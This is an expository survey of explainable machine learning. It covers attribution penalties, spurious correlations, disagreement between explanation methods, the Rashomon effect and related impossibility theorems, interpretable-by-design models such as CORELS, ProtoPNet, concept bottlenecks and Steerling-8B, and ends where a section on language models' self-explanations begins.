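Suppose a linear model has two inputs, one number for a horse's shape and another for a source tag, and the two are always equal in training. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, but a penalty on the tag leaves only a weight of 1 on the shape and 0 on the tag. For a horse without a tag, this model outputs 1, while a model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 outputs 0.5. The penalty doesn't worsen the fit because, in the training data, the shape carries the same information as the tag.

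The penalty does great damage if the marked feature is a suppressor. An expert might reasonably mark X₂ as irrelevant because it is unrelated to Y. With a strong penalty on X₂ and the variances used earlier, the best remaining model is 0.1 × X₁, which explains only 10% of the variation. Its output has a correlation of −0.95 with X₂, while the original output had none. This matters for fairness because, if X₂ were the effect of an applicant's sex on a test score, preventing the model from using it would make the predictions depend on sex.

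A gradient penalty can also fail to remove a dependence, because the gradient is close to zero where a unit such as tanh flattens out. Later methods penalise other kinds of explanation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) mentions one by Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein that retrains image models so that their LRP maps align with meaningful concepts.

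Developers can sometimes remove a fault without retraining the model. Kauffmann and colleagues found the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text and removed them. Accuracy on trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures rose very slightly, to 85.2%. They also blurred every picture before D2Neighbors received it, which raised the model's score with the smoother resizing from 0.80 to 0.93. These are large improvements for simple repairs, but the researchers tested the repairs on the same faults they had set out to remove. Blurring could also hide real defects that are visible only in fine detail.

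Allouche and Keshet use relevance while a model is running. They study models that answer questions about pictures or sounds and sometimes describe things that aren't there. For each word the model generates, their method uses AttnLRP to calculate how much relevance falls on the picture and how much on the text. It then makes small temporary changes to the keys and values in the attention layers to move relevance towards the picture, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. They call the method LIME, which is unrelated to the older LIME.

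The method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best rival method reached 87.0%. In captions, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present (72%, down from 75.2%). The picture's share of relevance, which the method is designed to increase, rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The share of the picture's relevance that fell on the object in question also rose, from 0.27 to 0.35, although the method had no information about where the object was.

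These results show that relevance is a useful signal for steering a model. They are weaker evidence that the scores correctly explain the original mistakes, because a signal can improve answers without being a faithful description. The method treats every part of the picture as worth more attention, so it would not stop a model from relying on a source tag. It is also slow, taking up to seven optimisation steps for every word.

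### Faults nobody suspects

All these corrections require somebody to have noticed the fault. The source tag was easy to notice because it was visible, sat in one corner and obviously had nothing to do with horses. The neural network that did not rely on the tag had a less obvious fault. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others, and the padding on aeroplane images was usually plain blue. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without seeing this, and found it only when SpRAy sorted the aeroplane heatmaps into distinct groups. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

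Other faults have no location for a heatmap to mark. For D2Neighbors, ordinary heatmaps put most of the relevance on the real defects and some on the background, which looks fairly harmless. Kauffmann and colleagues identified the noise only when they divided the relevance among coarse and fine patterns as well as among pixels.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on artefacts they had planted in the images, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tested feature attributions, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training examples. None was effective when the artefact was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the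 model did not use.

Comparing error rates between groups can reveal such a fault without an explanation of the model's outputs. In the X-ray study, splitting the test results by source would have shown that all the false alarms came from the newer collection. But this works only if someone has recorded each image's source and thinks to make the comparison.

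## Why several explanations can fit the same data

Two analysts can give different reasons for the same loan refusal without either making a mistake. They may have applied different explanation methods to one model, or the same method with different random samples. They may also have explained different models that predict equally well. More computation reduces the disagreement between repeated runs, but it does not determine which method to use or which model to explain.

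### Different methods, one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the scores directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

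Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these complaints. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

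Explanation methods can disagree about which inputs mattered most to a model's output. In one test, which used a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each (the COMPAS dataset), 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

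The feature agreement figures for COMPAS need care because they compare the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% on average. Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but plain gradients disagreed strongly with gradient times input. For example, Anna's two blood values both have a gradient of 2, but multiplying each gradient by its blood value gives 4 and 8.

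Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements at work, 12 had only personal rules of thumb, or no way at all, to resolve them. This 86% is the study's most quoted figure.

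*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, and lets the developer choose how much agreement to aim for. This produces a different model, so it doesn't show which explanation of the original was right. Since attribution methods tend to agree when a model is nearly linear, the training probably works partly by making the model more linear, which may reduce its accuracy.

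### One method, repeated runs

KernelSHAP, like LIME, relies on random samples. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) compared the effect of this sampling with the effect of retraining the model. They used a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and counted a pair as unstable if the order of its two features changed in more than 10% of the runs. They first ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, drawing a new background sample each time to stand in for absent features. Then they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

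| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 cases | 47 (11%) |
| Background sample of 200 cases | 18 (4%) |
| The network | 380 (87%) |

Larger samples therefore remove much of the noise but require more computing. The 87% figure may overstate the effect of changing the network, because in most of these experiments each new random seed also changed the test cases. In a similar experiment with decision trees, keeping the test cases the same reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

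### Equally good models

Researchers call the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, define the Rashomon set as

R = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f_opt) + ε},

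where F is the class of models under consideration, f_opt is the best model in it, and ε is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate.

Suppose a borrower's ability to repay is exactly income + savings, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. An income-heavy model computes 1.5 × income + 0.5 × savings, and a savings-heavy model computes 0.5 × income + 1.5 × savings. Each has a mean squared error of 0.025 and explains 99.4% of the variation, so both are in the Rashomon set if ε is 0.025, even though one gives income three times the weight of savings and the other does the reverse. If the two features were uncorrelated, each model would explain only 75%. In the extreme case, one feature is an exact copy of the other and their correlation is 1, which also leaves a relevance matrix undetermined.

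Kaden and colleagues trained 100 small networks on each of three datasets, one of which came from the adrenal tumour study. They kept the networks with about average accuracy and grouped them by how much importance each network gave each feature. Each dataset produced two or three groups. They suggest showing experts one explanation per group, which leaves the choice between explanations to the experts.

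The groups of networks based on Shapley values hardly matched those based on relevances calculated from the weights. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance, the agreement was 0.07 for the tumour data. Whether two networks count as using the same strategy therefore depends on the method of measuring importance.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have three properties at once. They start with a score for each feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute Shapley value.

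- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more.

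A ranking of income and savings cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for every model. But the savings-heavy model gives savings more importance, so a ranking faithful to that model must put savings first. Starting with savings fails in the same way for the income-heavy model.

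The proof is correct and almost obvious, since one ranking cannot match two models with different rankings. Caraker and colleagues call it deliberately simple. "Faithful" here means only that the ranking follows the importance scores, so a ranking can be faithful even if the scores misdescribe what the model computes. Stability is also a strong requirement for an explanation of one model, since a lender with a fixed model can keep a faithful and complete ranking until someone retrains the model. The theorem matters more when people treat the ranking as a fact about borrowers, or expect the reasons for refusals to stay the same after retraining.

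The important question is therefore how often the premise holds for trained models. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Correlation alone is not enough to reverse the ranking. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features, and none changed order because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. It remains unclear how large that difference must be to keep the order stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, they report in one table that the order changed 48% of the time and in another that it never changed.

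Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Lean cannot check whether real training produces models with that property, and they acknowledge that one step in the argument that it always does is informal.

Their results on the size of the effect depend on up to 16 assumptions, including further ones about the models. Many concern gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. For a correlation of 0.95, the theory predicts that the dominant feature in a group gets about 10 times as many splits as the others. The measured ratio was 2.2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Caraker and colleagues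 add a correction that fits the single-split trees better, but the formulas are rough guides at best.

### The survey and the credit example

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a dataset unstable if at least one pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

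*The Attribution Impossibility* presents the 68% in its introduction as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. But the survey counted a dataset if even one pair of minor features changed order more than 10% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But overcounting is likely too. A pair whose order truly changes 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and with 30 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90%. This may explain part of why the share of counted datasets rises with the number of features.

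One paper gives the hypothetical example of a lender who retrains a model 20 times and finds that income and the ratio of debt to income are each the top factor about half the time. The main reason the lender must give a refused applicant therefore depends on the random seed. In the paper's own artificial loan data, the same two features had a correlation of 0.99 but changed order only 8% of the time. Another simulation, with five correlated kinds of income such as salary and bonus, gives stronger evidence of the problem. For 43% of its 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models supplied it.

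### Ties, averages and ranges

The simplest response to the theorem is to give up completeness and report ties. In one simulation with moderately correlated features, the order of a pair changed 16% of the time. Not ranking features whose confidence intervals overlapped cut this to 0.2%, but left only about 22 of the 40 pairs ranked. A tie is accurate if the data don't favour either feature, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know which of two sensors the installed model depends on.

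Caraker and colleagues prefer to train many models and average each feature's importance over them. Averaging 25 models reduced how often features changed order from 16–19% to 3–4% in the simulation, but only from 45% to 30% for the least stable pair in the breast cancer data. That pair's rate reached zero with 50 models, but probably because they had trained only 50, so only one average was possible. Even if two features are exactly interchangeable, each new average will put one slightly ahead by chance, so the analyst needs a rule for when a difference is too small to report.

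The average does not explain the one model in use. Averaging the income-heavy and savings-heavy models gives each feature a weight of 1, which is wrong for both. If the lender uses the income-heavy model, one extra unit of income raises an applicant's score by 1.5. Telling the applicant that income and savings matter equally would describe such models as a group, not the one that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept that their average describes a population of models, and they advise developers debugging one model to report that model's own scores with a warning.

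A lender could avoid this mismatch by basing decisions on the average of the models' outputs. The Shapley values of that average are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values, so the averaged scores would exactly explain the output used for the decision. This works for signed scores, but not for the average absolute values that Caraker and colleagues use. The lender would also have to run every model for each applicant.

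Another option is to report the range of importance each feature has across the Rashomon set. Kaden and colleagues cite Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who proposed in 2019 to study a variable's importance over an entire class of models. In the loan example, with linear models and an ε of 0.025, the weight on income can be anything from about 0.5 to 1.5. If the model in use is in the set, its weight on income lies within this range, but the range doesn't show where. Doubling ε widens the range to about 0.3 to 1.7, and no rule determines the right ε. An analyst who only retrains a model a few times will probably see less than the full range.

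The sum of the two weights varies much less, from 1.84 to 2.16. The data determine how much income and savings matter together, but not how to divide that between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features, partly because it proves that separate scores cannot correctly describe even some simple functions of correlated features. Group scores don't show how much each feature within a group contributes, and somebody has to choose the groups.

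### What a score cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Attribution scores may not contain what many users want to know, even with one model, one method and no sampling error. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether the scores show how the output would change if a feature moved slightly from its present value. An applicant who wants to improve a result needs to know this, as does a developer checking whether a model responds to a watermark.

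Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, in the sense used for integrated gradients, if its scores add up to the model's output minus its baseline value. This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with ties. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to cite the theorem as proof that a method cannot have both.

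When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's score. In the four invented models below, the feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. The output follows straight lines between the points shown and continues in the same direction beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at and just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
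| Peaked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dipped | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Three models share a score of 1, although raising the feature above 1 increases one output, lowers another and leaves the third unchanged. The dipped model has a score of 0 but responds strongly to the feature. The scores correctly compare the outputs at 1 and 0, but they don't measure the slope at 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. A rule that uses only the score gives the same answer for the steady model and the peaked one, so it is wrong about one of them and, in the worst case, does no better than guessing.

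The theorem applies to model classes that can combine any behaviour of interest near the input with different linear pieces further away. These include moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units, but not linear models, whose scores do show the slopes. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood of the input, which it nearly always does. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which give the correct answer for small enough changes.

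People use Shapley values to predict small changes, though arguably they were never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The dipped model shows why a Shapley value near zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the scores work for networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better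 than guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model to answer it. For example, to learn whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, a lender can enter 20 incomes near the real one, keep everything else fixed and compare the outputs. The researchers used this procedure to establish the right answers in their experiments, so it was correct there by definition.

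The lender gets an answer to one question but no general list of what mattered. Each further question requires more runs of the model, and testing features one at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. The altered inputs may also be unrealistic, for instance if income rises while the debt-to-income ratio stays the same.

When explanation methods disagree on a precise question about one model, testing the model directly resolves the disagreement, because its outputs show the answer. Equally good models can still differ from each other. One more unit of income adds 1.5 points in the income-heavy model and 0.5 in the savings-heavy one, and each answer is correct for its own model.

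## The argument for models that are interpretable by design

A developer can avoid many disputes about explanations by building a model that people can read in the first place. The best-known case for doing so comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version in 2019. By a "black box", Rudin means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

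- An explanation that is separate from the model must be wrong about it somewhere.
- In high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, such errors can do serious harm.
- On tables of data with meaningful features, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a complicated one.
- People should therefore use the readable model for these decisions.

### Whether a separate explanation must be wrong

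Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model only 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its readers don't know when.

This is true of surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. A surrogate may match most of the complicated model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on other features that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

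But many explanations aren't meant to imitate the whole model, and an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "A slightly higher b would raise Anna's score by 2 points per unit" is exactly true, although it leaves out nearly everything about the model that scores her blood.

An explanation can be correct but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels that influenced the network, but neither shows why it chose one label over the other.

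A more defensible premise is that any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and that readers can't tell from the explanation alone whether the omission matters to them. This is weaker than Rudin's claim, because a developer with one narrow question can still get an exact answer by running the model, but it is a good reason not to base an important decision on a single general-purpose explanation. A readable model is its own explanation, so nothing is left out, although people can still misread it, for instance by taking a suppressor's large weight as a sign that the feature predicts the target.

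### Errors in explanations and errors in predictions

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that even one false positive or false negative could be too many in a high-stakes decision. If so, a small loss of accuracy matters too. Suppose a complicated model misses 100 of 10,000 sick patients and a readable one misses 110. The readable model is then the better choice only if being able to read it helps doctors catch at least ten more of the missed cases than they would with the complicated one.

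Rudin gives practical reasons to expect fewer mistakes with a simple, open model. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they could see it in a published model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of each other, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

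### Accuracy on tables of data

For data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found a model with three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

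share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them. It found the best list in under a minute.

Anyone who reads the list can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no prior offences, and can object to that. But the comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence that simple models can match complicated ones, because COMPAS is a black box due to its secrecy. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation indicates people could interpret it if the company published it. Her better evidence is that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones have been about equally accurate at predicting new arrests for many types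 of crime.

Rudin also rejects the general trade-off between accuracy and explainability that DARPA's notional graph shows. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black-Box Counterparts?* (2024) compared transparent and black-box methods on 110 datasets. The transparent methods were the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the sparsity-ranked lasso, which puts a heavier penalty on interactions and powers of features. The black-box methods were random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks.

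| Share of datasets where | Numeric outcome | Yes/no outcome |
|---|---|---|
| the sparsity-ranked lasso did best | 23.1% | 34.8% |
| the ordinary lasso did best | 15.4% | 22.7% |
| the sparsity-ranked lasso came within 5% of the best method | about 67% | 69.7% |

These results support the claim that readable models are often competitive, but the comparison favoured them. The researchers were testing their own method, and they limited the neural networks to hidden layers of at most five units and the boosted trees to three levels. Random forests, which were tested more fairly, did about as well as the sparsity-ranked lasso on most datasets and far better on a handful. The sparsity-ranked lasso also fell more than 5% short of the best method on about a third of the datasets, and even a 5% difference could matter in medicine.

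A general reason to expect readable models to do well on such data is that a large Rashomon set (the models that are about equally accurate) may contain a simple one. Rudin acknowledges that finding it can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge, but she argues that a flawed decision would be worse. She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her less strict proposal is to make organisations report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

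Every dataset in the 110-dataset study had fewer than 10,000 cases and at most 50 features. Images and text are different because a single pixel or letter means very little, so a useful model has to build its own features from thousands of them. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate for images, but she argues that developers can still make parts of a deep network readable.

### Asthma and pneumonia

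Even with a readable model, people need to know enough to notice what is wrong with it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, along with terms for some pairs of features:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Doctors could look at each term on its own, and the asthma term lowered the predicted risk of death. This matched the data, because hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had kept them alive.

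The same problem had come up in the 1990s, when researchers trained several kinds of model on pneumonia data. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, since it had probably learned the same thing and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

Someone who suspected the problem could have found it in the neural network by changing "asthma" from yes to no and comparing the outputs. The additive model makes the effect visible even to people who do not suspect it. But to recognize the effect as misleading, readers still had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that the data recorded deaths after treatment, not the risk without it. They might have accepted an equally misleading effect for an unfamiliar blood test.

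An additive model is also easy to repair, because developers can delete or change the asthma term and leave the others alone. If they instead removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, it could learn the same effect through features associated with asthma.

### Comparing image parts with prototypes

Part-prototype networks apply the idea of a readable model to images. They resemble the prototype classifiers that learn a distance between cases, but they compare parts of a picture, and they use features that a neural network has learned. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, describe how the original version, ProtoPNet, works:

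1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid, with a list of numbers for each location.
2. The model compares every location with every prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
3. A final layer multiplies these similarities by positive weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

Here is an invented example with two species of bird.

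| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, beak | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Species A, wing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Species B, beak | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Species B, wing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Species A scores higher, 2.1 points to 1.4, mostly because of the beak. Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, then replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training picture, and finally adjusts the weights in the last layer. Because each prototype is now a training patch, a user can see which patch the model compared with the new bird's beak.

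The points describe the last step exactly, but they don't explain the similarity of 0.9. A deep network produces that number, and the two beaks may have matched in shape, colour or texture. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 45 papers published between 2019 and 2024 and found this to be a common complaint. Models also match patches that people consider dissimilar, and a study in 2022 measured a clear gap between human and model judgments of similarity. Some prototypes show only the background, and others are near duplicates. Training the same model again can produce different prototypes, so readable models also have the problem of several equally good explanations.

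*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared prototypes for breast scans and images of bowel polyps with regions that physicians had marked, and found only partial agreement. The score was the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover, and it averaged 0.25, with a spread of 0.29. Two boxes of equal size with that average score share 40% of their area. But a small prototype entirely inside a large polyp could also score 0.25, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model used the wrong place.

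Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether prototypes are meaningful. In *Comprehensive evaluation of prototype neural networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet with two later designs, using existing metrics and several new ones of their own. Elhadri and colleagues report that tests with domain experts on real tasks are rare because they are so expensive.

### Predicting through named concepts

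Concept-bottleneck networks use named concepts instead of sample patches. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present, and a second part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. In the original version, from 2020, the second part is a weighted sum.

Suppose a network judges photographs of moles. It gives "irregular border" a value of 0.8 and "several colours" a value of 0.5, with weights of 3 and 2, so the cancer score is (3 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.5) = 3.4. A doctor who can see that the border is regular can change 0.8 to 0, which lowers the score to 1.0, a correction that heatmaps don't allow.

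Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer, and it minimises the error on each. Reducing the prediction error can distort the concept estimates. If clinics photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, the network can predict better by raising "irregular border" slightly whenever it detects a ruler. Researchers call this concept leakage. The arithmetic from concepts to score is still exact, but the "irregular border" value now partly reflects the ruler. Training the two parts separately stops the prediction error from affecting the concept estimates, though they can still be wrong.

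### Language models

When Rudin wrote, developers could often choose between a black box and a readable model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that in many areas they no longer can, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes using a Bayesian network for the reasoning, which is a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. For a benefit claim, experts would choose variables such as income and residency and specify how they affect eligibility. A language model would read the claimant's documents and propose values for the variables, the Bayesian network would calculate the result, and a language model would put it into words.

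A claimant could then challenge a specific variable or rule, but the language model's reading of the documents would remain opaque. The Bayesian network can return inconsistent values for rechecking, though a wrong income that is consistent with the other values would go undetected. Leonelli's proposal is conceptual, and he calls the step from text to variables the most technically uncertain part.

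The company Guide Labs has instead built concepts into a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, 64 at a time. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits its internal state into three parts that add up exactly to that state: known concepts with names, unknown concepts that the model learned on its own, and a remainder. Each possible token's score is the sum of the contributions from these parts.

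No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team made one. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for a sample of documents, and a program grouped the tags into clusters. Filtering, naming and merging the clusters produced a library of 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts. To check the names, nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with 100 concepts. In 55% of responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

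Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to the model's predictions. This figure includes unknown concepts, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the output a person could follow. For example, if a token's score of 10 came from 2 points of known concepts, 7 of unknown concepts and 1 of remainder, the concept module would account for 90% of the score, but the known concepts would supply only 20%.

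Steerling-8B attributes an output to the words of the prompt using integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. This is a better baseline than zero because the model saw masked tokens throughout its training. Madsen and colleagues add that the path from the mask to the real token also passes through states the model was trained on, which is doubtful because each token in training was either masked or present, never a mixture. The third kind of explanation retrieves training text similar to the output, though Madsen and colleagues say this text may not have influenced the output.

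The averages below compare the model with others of similar size. They cover seven tests before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and six after it.

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
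| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers on average. That is roughly right before instruction training, when the peers average 57.8. After instruction training, the peers average 45.4 and Steerling-8B is 26% below them. The peers are also all older and much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance a model loses by being interpretable. Some of the gap also came from ordinary mistakes, because the team masked too much text late in training and included too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens partly corrected this.

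For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow, but their fitted curves are less conclusive. For models that predict the next word, the estimated lowest possible error falls from 1.86 to 1.19 when the module is added. Taken literally, this means that restricting a model to concepts would improve its best possible predictions, which is hard to believe. The researchers suggest that the curves may mislead because the concept library made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, which probably held the small models back and made the improvement with scale look steeper.

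People can also use the named concepts to control the output by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state, which is called steering. After the main training run, steering had no effect for about a third of the less common concepts. The team then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, and its combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Simply describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

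Guide Labs produced these results itself, and language models did much of the judging, including scoring how well concepts matched their names and how well steering worked. The team does not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept module makes the step from concepts to words readable, but the network that decides which concepts are present is still a transformer with billions of weights. Rudin allows for a spectrum between fully transparent models and lightly constrained ones, and Steerling-8B is much further from the transparent end than a list of three rules.

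## Language models' accounts of themselves

Most language models, unlike Steerling-8B, have no named concepts to read, but a user can ask one why it gave an answer. The reply is a rationale, and it can't have influenced the answer because the model writes it afterward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, but factors it doesn't mention may also affect the answer. Researchers can also ignore what the model writes and try to work out its internal computation from the network itself.

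### How a model adds 36 and 59

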